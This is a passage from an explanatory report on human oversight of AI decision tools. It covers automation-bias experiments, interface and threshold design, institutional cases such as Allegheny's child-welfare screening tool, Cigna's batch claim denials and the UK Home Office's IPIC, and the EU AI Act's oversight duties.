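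Explanations may still help a little with some kinds of error. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a 2023 JAMA study by Jabbour and colleagues, who gave clinicians predictions from deliberately biased AI models. The predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by just over 11 percentage points without an explanation and by about 9 points with one. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, wrong AI suggestions misled people whether they appeared as a label alone, with written reasoning or with highlighted text. With the label alone, experienced tutors answered incorrectly on 66% of the questions the AI got wrong, and members of the public on 75.5%.

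Explanations seem to help when they make the answer easier to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research that treats checking as a decision that weighs effort against its benefits, and in which easily understood explanations reduced overreliance. Bernstein and colleagues tested a similar idea by drawing a box around the region that the sham AI had marked as suspicious. With the box, the radiologists missed 21% of the cancers that the AI had wrongly labelled "normal", compared with 33% without it.

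That result is odd, though, because an X-ray with a "normal" label had no box on it. The researchers suggest that boxes on the other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, which left them more attention for those without boxes. Practice could also explain the result, since the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read the same X-rays three times.

For hiring, the closest equivalent might be to split a single score into several. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that rating candidates on several factors helped people resist bad advice more than a single score from zero to five did. Separate ratings would let the recruiter see that the accountant had scored zero for education, which she could check in seconds. But the used-car experiment suggests that she might believe a wrong score if the other ratings all pointed the same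 way.

### Making people stop and think

Designers can also slow the overseer down. They might make her answer before she sees the AI's advice, show the advice only if she asks for it, or delay it while she thinks. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing functions because they are meant to interrupt quick, habitual responses.

Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing functions in 2021 by asking people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal and replace it. Agudo and colleagues found that people who answered before seeing a wrong AI suggestion did better and followed it less often than people who saw it first, although no group completely avoided its influence. Forcing functions take time and effort, and Mishra and colleagues describe that effort as a trade-off for less overreliance. The veterinary study found that one of them, judging first, took no extra time, but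 it might well slow down a busy recruiter.

It matters whether a screen adds effort to accepting the AI's answer or to rejecting it. A forcing function makes the overseer think before she accepts an answer, whereas the text box on Screen A gives her extra work only if she disagrees. An employer who wants written reasons could ask for them on a random sample of acceptances as well as on overrides, so that neither choice is always easier. That would also produce better records, but we don't yet know whether people would write anything useful.

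Simply reminding people that they are responsible may do little. In the hiring research that BrainFacts describes, telling users that the final decision was theirs didn't help. Dratsch, however, suggested to RSNA that users who feel accountable for their decisions would be less prone to automation bias.

### Showing the AI's answer only in some cases

If people follow doubtful answers even when the screen labels them as doubtful, the system could withhold those answers. Wang and colleagues used their knee data to identify the range of AI outputs that would mislead clinicians more often than correct them. The outputs for 16 of the 200 scans fell into this range. They then estimated what would have happened if the clinicians had diagnosed those 16 scans without AI and the rest with it.

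The number of misleading cases fell by 42%, from 132 to 77, but total mistakes fell by only 9%, from 290 to 265. The AI also helped clinicians correct slightly fewer mistakes, 806 instead of 833. The reduction in total mistakes is still worth having, but the estimate may be optimistic because the researchers used the same 200 scans to choose the range and to estimate its benefit. They also reused the clinicians' earlier answers instead of running a third round, so nobody has seen how clinicians behave when the AI's answer is missing from some scans.

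*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to fairness. A medical AI system can be less accurate for some groups of patients than for others, so the paper uses a second model to withhold predictions that are likely to be poor. In hiring, such a system would show no score for the accountant if the tool was known to misread foreign diplomas.

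A missing answer can mislead people, however. When the AI tool in the Nottingham study missed a cancer, the screen showed no marks, and readers caught far fewer cancers in those cases. A screen that withholds an answer therefore has to state that the AI gave no assessment, or the overseer may conclude that the AI found nothing wrong.

### Alert thresholds

Most AI systems that raise alerts calculate a number and alert the user if it passes a threshold. Setting the threshold low means fewer missed problems but more false alerts, as with an overseer's own threshold.

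People give a lot of weight to the alert itself. In the veterinary study, a red triangle appeared next to a finding if the AI's confidence was at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's results immediately reported 20% of findings with a confidence of 55% to 59%, and 48% of those with a confidence of 60% to 65%, even though they could see the confidence number in both cases. Among radiologists who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's results, the increase was smaller, from 25% to 40%. An engineer can therefore change what experts report by moving the alert threshold a few points, even if the model and the displayed numbers stay the same.

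The Nottingham study suggests that a low threshold for marking may be the safer choice for mammograms. When the AI wrongly marked a cancer-free image, readers correctly reported no cancer 39% of the time, compared with 21% without AI. But when the AI failed to mark a cancer, readers were far more likely to miss it than they were without AI. The drawback of a low threshold is that each extra mark takes time to examine. AuntMinnie reports that the median reading time rose from 25 seconds for images with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more.

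### Keeping the AI's answer on record

People may hesitate to contradict an AI system if someone could later hold the disagreement against them. Bernstein and colleagues tested this by changing what they told radiologists about the sham AI results. In one session, the radiologists believed that the results would stay on file, and in another that the researchers would delete them. The AI results themselves were identical. The table gives the error rates for the 12 X-rays on which the AI was wrong:

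| Condition | Cancers missed when the AI result was "normal" | Unnecessary follow-ups when the AI result was "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists made both kinds of error less often when they expected the AI's result to be deleted, but only the difference in unnecessary follow-ups was statistically significant. The researchers think radiologists saw agreeing with the AI as legally safer if its result was kept on file.

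These differences rest on very few decisions. Six radiologists took part, and the researchers excluded one who had partly seen through the cover story. The remaining five each read eight X-rays per condition, which makes 40 decisions, so a difference of 5.5 percentage points amounts to about two decisions. The figures for missed cancers rest on only 20 decisions per condition. The harm from wrong AI results is large enough to be credible despite the small sample, but the benefit of deletion might not be.

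Deleting the AI's output would also have a serious drawback, because an employer that deleted every score couldn't find out later that the tool had marked down everyone with a foreign diploma. It might be better to keep the score, store the overseer's first judgement as well, and reassure her that disagreement is a normal part of the job. No experiment has compared that option with deletion.

### What overseers ask for

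These experiments measure errors but show little about what it is like to oversee an AI system all day. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* addresses this with workshops for twelve people with grading experience, in four groups of three. They first checked points that an OpenAI model had given to answers in psychology and programming tests. In a second session, they built paper prototypes of a better screen for the job.

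Most participants went back to grading every answer themselves, even though they found this frustrating. One blamed the layout, which looked just like exams they had graded before. Some felt useless or bored, and some weren't sure who would be responsible for a mistake. One participant focused on answers with full marks because that seemed efficient, but felt bad that every correction took points away from a student. Another looked for students the AI was about to fail by mistake, and had a better experience than the others.

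The participants' comments pointed to four needs. They wanted to understand their own role, to understand what the AI could do and how it reached its results, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with other people or with the AI. The researchers combined these needs with a theory of what makes work satisfying, and arrived at twelve considerations for designers:

- **Stimulation:** varied skills and a meaningful contribution.
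- **Mastery:** an understanding of the AI, an understanding of the overseer's role, and feedback on progress and on the effects of interventions.
- **Autonomy:** some freedom over when and how to check.
- **Relationships:** contact with colleagues, a connection to the people affected, and a suitable way of interacting with the AI.
- **Tolerable demands:** a manageable load and no conflict between the overseer's tasks and the AI's.

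The prototypes included filters for borderline cases, progress bars, and a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers with colleagues. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each test so that the overseer wouldn't feel obliged to grade every one. This may well make the work more bearable, but an answer nobody looks at keeps the AI's grade, which moves the overseer from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

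One participant wanted to start with the cases in which the AI was least confident. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI got 76 of 122 low-confidence questions wrong, so an overseer who concentrated on them would find many errors and have few correct answers to change by mistake. But when the screen showed the AI's two best answers, people did much better on the questions the AI had got right and no better on those it had got wrong. Sorting by confidence can direct an overseer to cases where the AI is likely to be wrong, but she may need to work on them without seeing its answer.

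No one has tested whether the prototypes help people catch more errors, and some features could lead people to miss more. For example, several participants wanted a human-like AI that they could talk to as a colleague, and the researchers warn that this could encourage overreliance.

### What carries over to other settings

Studies of many tasks have found that wrong AI answers lead both experts and beginners into errors, but the size of the effect varies a great deal. In the veterinary study, seeing the AI's results first clearly influenced minor findings but had almost no effect on critical ones, perhaps because the radiologists took more care with those. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a 2026 pilot study, concludes that readers respond differently to AI prompts in different types of imaging. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*,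 a review from the same year, points out that no comparable experiment has exposed ultrasound operators to deliberately wrong suggestions during live scanning. Results from one hospital department can't safely be applied to another without a test, let alone to recruitment.

False alarms even had opposite effects in two studies. Those from the sham AI made Bernstein's radiologists order more unnecessary follow-ups, whereas the readers in Nottingham wrongly reported cancer on falsely marked images less often with the AI (61%) than without it (79%). The displays might explain the difference. The sham system labelled a whole X-ray "abnormal", while the commercial tool marked specific areas and gave each a score, sometimes as low as 10%. A low score next to a suspicious area may have reassured the readers.

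Judging first works only if people are reasonably good at the task. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues used, people had to spot fake hotel reviews and were right 51.1% of the time without help, barely better than guessing. On that dataset, independent judgement with a tiebreaker did worse than AI advice with explanations. A recruiter who can't predict who will do the job well would gain little from recording her prediction early, although she could still notice a diploma that the tool had missed.

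The AI systems in experiments also make far more errors than a usable product would. Dratsch's sham system was wrong in 12 of 40 cases after the training set. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used brain scans, and half of the cases contained at least one false alarm. Overseers who see an error once a week may become less watchful than these participants, but they also have real patients or applicants to worry about and more time to learn the system's weaknesses.

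These findings make it risky for a law to require a particular feature. The used-car display would have met a requirement for explanations, and the knee display a requirement for confidence scores, yet people still followed wrong answers on both. There is better evidence for requiring recruiters to judge candidates before they see the AI's answer, but it comes largely from studies of dog X-rays and fictional court cases. Such a rule would also do little to protect the accountant if the recruiter changed her mind as soon as she saw the 31.

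## How do workload, authority and incentives change what overseers do?

Most people in the display experiments could reject the AI's answer without asking anyone, and no employer gained or lost from their choices. A recruiter at work has a manager, other applications waiting and perhaps a target for how many to clear each week. A county hotline, a health insurer and an immigration department have all given their staff similar computer recommendations, which a person may accept or refuse. How staff responded seems to have depended a good deal on the other conditions of their jobs.

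### A hotline where staff often said no

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania receives about 15,000 calls a year about possible child abuse or neglect and can't investigate them all, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Call workers decide which ones to pass on to an investigator. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the tool's first 17 months of use.

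The tool uses public records to estimate how likely each child is to end up in care or to be the subject of another call. The worker sees one score from 1 to 20, the highest for any child in the case. If a child's score for placement in care reaches 18, the screen labels the call a "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still close the case without an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

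That is a higher price than the written reason on Screen A, yet workers and their supervisors closed about a third of the labelled cases. They also did so more often when the label was wrong. A technical fault had been feeding false zeros into the model, so some families got a score that was too high or too low. The researchers later worked out what each score should have been:

| Calls | Share investigated |
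|---|---|
| Before the tool: calls that would have earned the label | 58% |
| With the tool: calls that should have carried the label | 71% |
| With the tool: calls that did carry it | 66% |
| With the tool: calls that carried it by mistake | 57% |

Staff overrode 43% of the mistaken labels, but they also declined to investigate about 29% of the calls that warranted investigation. This gives a d' of about 0.4, well below the 1.5 of the overseer in the 1,000-case example. That figure probably understates their skill, because investigating isn't always the right decision even when the risk score is correct. An investigator may have visited the same family a week earlier, for example. The county also never expected workers to follow the score every time.

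Workers did better with scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated ones to an investigator, compared with around 30% of the others. The investigators' findings supported these decisions. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15% of the rest.

De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't vary the working conditions, so their explanations are informed guesses. The workers had heard the call themselves and could still open the county's records, which held the correct information. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived, and people hired later may not have the same skill. I think the county's limited capacity may also have mattered. It investigated about 45% of calls both before and after introducing the tool, apparently because it lacked the staff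 to investigate more, so a supervisor who refused every override would have had to leave other families uninvestigated.

The workers corrected individual cases but apparently didn't discover the fault that linked them. The researchers think displaying the model's inputs might have exposed the fault, but might instead have led workers to stop checking the original records.

Later research in the county is less reassuring. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes one study in which the tool's recommendations were racially biased and workers reduced the bias by overriding them. In another, workers had received so little information about the tool that they made a game of guessing how it worked. The county replaced the original model in late 2018, so the override rates come from a version it no longer uses.

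### A signature every 1.2 seconds

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system used by Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. PXDX compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepts for each diagnosis. Claims that don't match go to a human overseer, a doctor employed by Cigna as a medical director, who signs the denials in batches. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records, and one said that 50 denials took ten seconds.

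Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of work in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Cigna would have needed about nine doctors working full time to give each of those 121,000 claims the 84 seconds that the recruiter had for an application.

The doctors who served as Cigna's medical directors needed more time to disagree with the system than to agree with it. Every month they received a spreadsheet showing how quickly they had cleared their PXDX cases. Nobody outside Cigna knows how often they rejected a proposed denial, since the figures ProPublica saw include only the denials.

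Cost savings explain the speed of these reviews. Normally, a nurse and a doctor handled a medical denial, which could cost Cigna a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper to pay small claims. The cost of careful review therefore protected patients from some denials. Batch signing removed that protection, even though a doctor still signed the denials. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, its staff estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials and save $2.4 million a year. Cigna added the test, although its staff also expected "a negative customer experience".

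Cigna learns of few mistaken denials because few patients appeal. An insurer that counted only successful appeals as errors would conclude that its doctors made almost none. Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial. Even that would be high for the United States, where customers appealed about 0.2% of the more than 49 million denials that insurers issued in 2021, according to federal data cited by PBS. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, partly because van Terheyden had no earlier record of the deficiency that the test was meant to find. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

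Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings, denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them, and said that nobody is denied care, since the review happens after treatment. Two members of its health plans then sued in a federal court in California. The Hospitalist reports that they allege Cigna broke a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed.

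### What state laws on claim denials add

Many states already required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denied it on medical grounds, and a doctor signed every PXDX denial at Cigna. A law that only requires a human to make the decision would therefore change little there.

Newer state laws go further. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed professional who is competent in the clinical question to issue denials based on medical necessity. It also requires any AI tool used in the review to consider the patient's own medical history. Since September 2025, Texas has barred firms that review claims from using an automated system to make such denials, even in part. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, most directly addresses the problem with PXDX. It requires a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise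 independent medical judgement and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

Nobody can review 50 claims individually in ten seconds, so batch signing looks hard to defend under the Arizona law. But none of the three laws sets a minimum time per claim, and to find out how long the doctors took, a regulator would need internal records like the ones ProPublica obtained. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. A federal law governs those plans.

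### The written reason at the Home Office

The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) that searches immigration records and recommends which case an official should act on next. The official accepts or rejects the recommendation. In November 2024, Eastern Eye (2024) reported that IPIC covered the cases of about 41,000 people facing removal.

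The campaign group Privacy International spent a year obtaining documents about the tool. According to its *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, as the recruiter does on Screen A. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that officials with targets and a backlog will accept recommendations because it is easier.

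The Home Office gave a quite different account of the same tool to the ICO, the UK's information regulator, whose *Decision notice* (2024) ruled on how much the ministry had to disclose. The ministry said that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. It added that accepting a recommendation has no effect until an official enters the action in a separate casework system. If so, accepting also takes two steps, although the second may be little more than data entry.

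These accounts don't necessarily conflict. A department can have no target for the share of rejections but still have one for the number of cases completed, which could discourage rejections. The two sides do disagree about what the tool is for. Privacy International says the training materials mention deportations and bail conditions, while the Home Office says the tool only helps decide the order of work. The ICO accepted the Home Office's account, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could keep documents secret and didn't study how officials handle their cases.

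Neither side has published how often Home Office officials reject a recommendation. The rejection rate matters because an obstacle doesn't always stop people from overriding a tool. Workers in Allegheny needed a supervisor's approval, surely a bigger obstacle than a text box, and still overrode a third of the labels. The text box may do real harm at the Home Office, but the design alone can't prove it. The ministry's annual checks wouldn't settle the question either, because they sample the tool's data and rules and don't test whether officials reject the right recommendations.

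Migrants also have difficulty reporting mistakes because, according to Privacy International, the Home Office doesn't tell them that an algorithm has processed their data. In August 2025 the group complained to the regulator about IPIC and a second tool used for electronic monitoring. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that the human review may be so limited that some decisions legally count as fully automated. Computer Weekly reports that the regulator could ban unlawful uses of the tools. Privacy International has announced no ruling.

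### When the employer benefits from the biased answer

In these three cases we can't separate the effect of the institution from the effect of the task. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, had more control in a large experiment on discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy in the summer of 2023. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

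The applicants were 528 real members of the public who, earlier that year, had added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a sum of money to return to a lender. The recruiters' pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved, and the bankers' pay depended on how much money one of their chosen applicants had returned.

A third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received advice from a "generic" system that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers told these participants more than most real overseers learn about their tools, showing them how much weight the system gave to each characteristic and warning them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

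The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair system, while the generic one led them to discriminate against both women and Italians. The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, to about the same degree with either system as without AI.

Yet these people often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But their overrides didn't target the AI's bias, so enough of it remained to change the overall result. An employer could truthfully report that its recruiters reject nearly half of the AI's recommendations, and an auditor might well mistake this for vigorous oversight.

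Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. The generic hiring model was the more accurate of the two, at 91% against 85%. An employer that rewards recruiters only for productive hires creates the same conflict between reward and fairness, because the discriminatory advice then looks better. But no participant received a bonus for fairness or a penalty for discrimination, so we don't know how far a different incentive would have changed the result.

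Professionals from the experiment who volunteered for follow-up interviews saw their role as representing their employer's view and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, states that professionals often put company interests before fairness. The full report by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), adds that overseers often go along with an AI system's bias when it fits the organisation's norms. This is plausible, but it rests on interviews and group sessions with only 13 volunteers, so it deserves less confidence than the experimental results.

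If that is right, it also affects the accountant. Suppose the recruiter's manager says he wants people who "fit in quickly". A score of 31 for someone with a foreign diploma will then look like a sensible application of company policy, and even Screen B may only record the manager's preference before the tool repeats it. Participants did ask for guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well, both of which an employer could supply.

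### Who takes the blame

When van Terheyden read his denial letter, he suspected that the doctor who signed it had taken little care. He was right, but she hadn't designed the PXDX system, and her signature was the only part of it he could see.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". The human operator nearest to an accident takes the blame, despite having had only limited control. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish developed the idea in a 2019 article, using the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447. She argued that public attention in both cases settled on the operators' errors and away from the systems that had made those errors likely.

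The death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Arizona in 2018, fits the pattern fairly well. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the driver had been looking at her phone. It also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works. The case can fit Elish's idea even though the driver was partly at fault, because the idea requires only that an operator's share of the blame exceed her share of the control.

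Blame can also change how overseers decide. If a hotline worker in Allegheny closes a case that the tool labels mandatory and the child is later hurt, the record will show that she went against the tool. If she orders a needless investigation, the family suffers but she can point to the label. Requiring a supervisor's approval to override the label may partly offset this, because the supervisor shares the responsibility. The requirement makes overriding harder, but it could also make it safer for the worker if supervisors usually agree.

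A human reviewer can protect an organisation from blame even if she never catches an error. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticises the phrase "human in the loop" for suggesting a safety that nobody has demonstrated. It cites Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy and argued in 2022 that oversight policies let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then "shirk accountability" for the harm. The Cigna lawsuit suggests that this protection has limits, since the patients sued the company over how it had set up the review.

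### Planning for unreliable overseers

If overseers are often rushed, poorly motivated or biased, one response is to stop relying on their good qualities. Johann Laux proposed this in a 2023 article, calling the approach "institutionalised distrust". Democracies limit terms of office, divide powers and let courts review decisions because they don't assume that officials will be wise and honest, and Laux wants to treat the overseers of AI the same way. He sets out six principles, and the table lists possible measures based on them for the cases above.

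| Principle | Possible measure | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Officials give reasons for a sample of acceptances as well as for rejections | Home Office: only a rejection needs a reason |
| Periodical mandates | Overseers serve fixed terms and must pass a test to continue | Cigna: nobody checked whether doctors caught wrong denials |
| Collective decisions | Two people judge the same case separately | Joint Research Centre: each professional's own bias went unchecked |
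| Limited competence | The department that saves money on denials doesn't set the reviewers' targets | Cigna: scorecards rewarded speed |
| Justiciability and accountability | An outsider can overturn the decision | Cigna: a second company doctor upheld the first |
| Transparency | The organisation publishes override rates and known faults | Home Office: no public rejection rate |

Some of these measures would probably work well. Seeded errors, in this case a few known wrong denials mixed in with the real ones, would have shown within a day whether anyone at Cigna was reading the claims. Transparency has already been useful in Allegheny, where the study was possible because the county disclosed the fault in its tool.

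Group decisions are less certain to help. The German professionals preferred German applicants and the Italians preferred Italian ones, so two recruiters from the same office might share the same prejudice. Members of a group can also influence one another, or all start from the same number. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a county where child-welfare workers saw a risk score only in team meetings, on a screen that displayed the household's highest score most prominently. Such a team can pool what its members know about the family, but it doesn't provide several independent checks on the score.

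Distrust can also backfire if an organisation directs it only at people who disagree with the machine. The written reason at the Home Office is already a form of justification, and Cigna's monthly scorecards were a form of supervision. Both put pressure on the overseer without any check on whether she was right. De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded almost the opposite from Allegheny, that designers should give staff the autonomy to contradict the tool. Distrust and autonomy are compatible if the checks apply equally to acceptances and overrides, and if someone other than the overseer's own manager carries them out. Laux's principles help most where an outside body can impose them, because an insurer that profits from quick denials has little reason to distrust the doctors who sign them.

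None of the six principles gives an overseer more time. Cigna would have needed about 78 doctors working full time for the two months to spend five minutes on each of those 300,000 claims. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PXDX, objected that individual review would add administrative expense to medicine. The expense is real, and patients would probably bear some of it through higher premiums. But Cigna could instead go back to paying the small claims that cost more to review than to settle.

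## What does the EU AI Act demand of providers and deployers?

The state laws on insurance denials regulate the reviewer, while the EU AI Act also regulates the product she works with. Article 14, in the European Commission's published text current to July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, including with "appropriate human-machine interface tools". A provider could therefore be in breach because of a poorly designed interface, even if the underlying model is accurate.

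Human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. In the hiring example, the provider should first try to make the tool recognise foreign diplomas. The recruiter is there to catch the mistakes that remain, so the provider can't rely on her to make up for a carelessly built tool.

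Article 14 also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably expected human behaviour. The intended purpose includes the conditions of use in the provider's instructions. If the provider assumes in those instructions that recruiters read every application, a recruiter who accepts scores without opening the files is arguably misusing the tool in a foreseeable way, and the provider should have designed the tool to account for this. On that reading, Screen A would be hard to defend, because recruiters must follow a link to see the application. Courts cannot test this argument until the duties start to apply.

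The safeguards must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. Providers can build them into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The provider of the ranking tool could program the screen to show the application first. Or it could leave Screen A as it is and add a line to the manual telling recruiters to read the application before looking at the score. That line would be easy to add but would probably change very little. Article 14 doesn't explicitly rank one method above the other, so a regulator who objected to the manual would have to argue that the resulting oversight isn't effective.

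### The five abilities

Article 14 lists five things that the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. For the ranking tool, the provider would have to disclose any known problems with foreign diplomas and would probably also have to let her view scores across many applicants. The Act does not specify whether the warning about diplomas must appear next to the accountant's score of 31 or can be deep in a manual.

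The AI Act also leaves open what counts as an anomaly. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss a hiring tool whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the best-performing group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise, but the employer may conclude that nothing is wrong because one more interview for a woman would close the gap. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the provider's threshold doesn't bind the overseer, here a recruiter, who has to apply EU non-discrimination law. Judges applying that law have relied more on context than on statistics.

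The system must also enable the overseer to remain aware of automation bias. A provider could supply a training module, or plant errors and tell her whether she caught them. It could also supply a banner reading "Be critical", which might satisfy the Act's wording without making her better at spotting wrong scores.

The third ability is interpreting the output correctly. The designer has to explain whether 31 is a percentile, a share of the job criteria or a prediction of performance. But a recruiter could understand what the number means and still not know that the tool had failed to read the diploma. Article 14 mentions "interpretation tools and methods" but doesn't require that they help anyone find mistakes.

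The overseer must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Both screens let the recruiter override a score before a rejection goes out. Reversing presumably also includes correcting a result afterwards, which would require a control for reopening a closed file. The text sets no limit on how much work an override may involve, so the recruiter would still formally be able to override a score if she first had to write a reason or search through three menus.

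Finally, she must be able to intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state. Suppose the employer has chosen the setting that rejects everyone scoring below 40 after 48 hours unless the recruiter objects. A stop button that halted the scoring but let the pending rejections go out would do little to protect the accountant. The designer would have to freeze those messages too, and somebody would then have to read the files without the tool. A provider could reasonably infer these steps from the purpose of the rule, but the text doesn't specify them.

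### Two people for a face match

The only numerical requirement in Article 14 is that at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a remote biometric match before the deployer acts on it.

Suppose each person catches 60% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones, like the overseer in the 1,000-case example. If their mistakes were independent, a false match would get past both of them 16% of the time, compared with 40% for one person. They would also reject 19% of true matches instead of 10%, because either can block a match. But their mistakes probably aren't independent. Both look at the same two faces after the software has declared a match, and a stranger who closely resembles the suspect may fool them both. The requirement to verify "separately" prevents one from copying the other, but both still start from the software's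 suggestion.

The requirement also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police forces and border authorities are among the most obvious users of such systems, but they can't exempt themselves without a basis in law.

Other safeguards still apply when police search recorded footage. According to the European Commission's page on Article 26, a force that uses such a system to look for a particular suspect or convicted person needs authorisation within 48 hours from a judge or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding. It doesn't need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts. The police also may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output. That puts at least one person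 back into the process, but the provision doesn't describe what this person has to do.

### What the employer owes the overseer

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For the ranking tool, competence might mean knowing what a foreign diploma is worth, or at least how to find out. Training would cover the tool's known weaknesses. A recruiter with authority could invite a low-scoring applicant without asking her manager, and support might include a colleague to consult about difficult cases. These are sensible readings, but the Act doesn't define any of these terms or set a minimum for them.

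Companies may be tempted to interpret the Act's oversight requirements loosely. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that firms point to an organisational chart and assume that it documents their oversight well enough, although a chart doesn't show whether the person assigned to oversight is able to do it.

In 2026 an EU amending regulation relaxed a related duty on AI literacy, which applies to AI systems of every risk level. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. The wording of Article 26 on overseers stayed the same. An employer with a high-risk tool therefore still has to choose a recruiter who is competent to oversee it, and offering her a course isn't enough by itself.

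Several other duties in Article 26 would help her indirectly. The employer must:

- use the tool according to the provider's instructions
- ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them
- monitor the tool, and suspend its use and report the matter if it has reason to think that the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months
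- tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them

The rule on input data matters if the employer's own application form has no field for foreign qualifications. The accountant would at least learn from the notice to applicants that a tool had been involved, although the duty in Article 26 doesn't include telling her that she scored 31.

Some deployers must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it, and describe their oversight measures in the assessment. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists these deployers as public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer isn't on the list, even though its hiring tool is high-risk.

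### Time, motivation and the cost of an override

Articles 14 and 26 cover the four conditions of effective oversight unevenly:

| Condition | What the Act requires | What it barely addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Ability to override and stop; authority | The cost of an override, and whether a manager can undo it |
| Epistemic access | Information on limitations; means of interpretation; competence and training | Whether the information is on the screen when she needs it |
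| Self-control | Awareness of automation bias; support | Time per case, fatigue and boredom |
| Fitting intentions | No direct requirement | Targets, pay and pressure from the employer |

The doctors who signed Cigna's denials, at a rate of one every 1.2 seconds, were qualified and presumably had the authority to refuse a proposed denial. A European organisation with similar staff working at that pace could still claim competence, training and authority on paper. Only the Act's requirement of "support" would then be left to address the lack of time.

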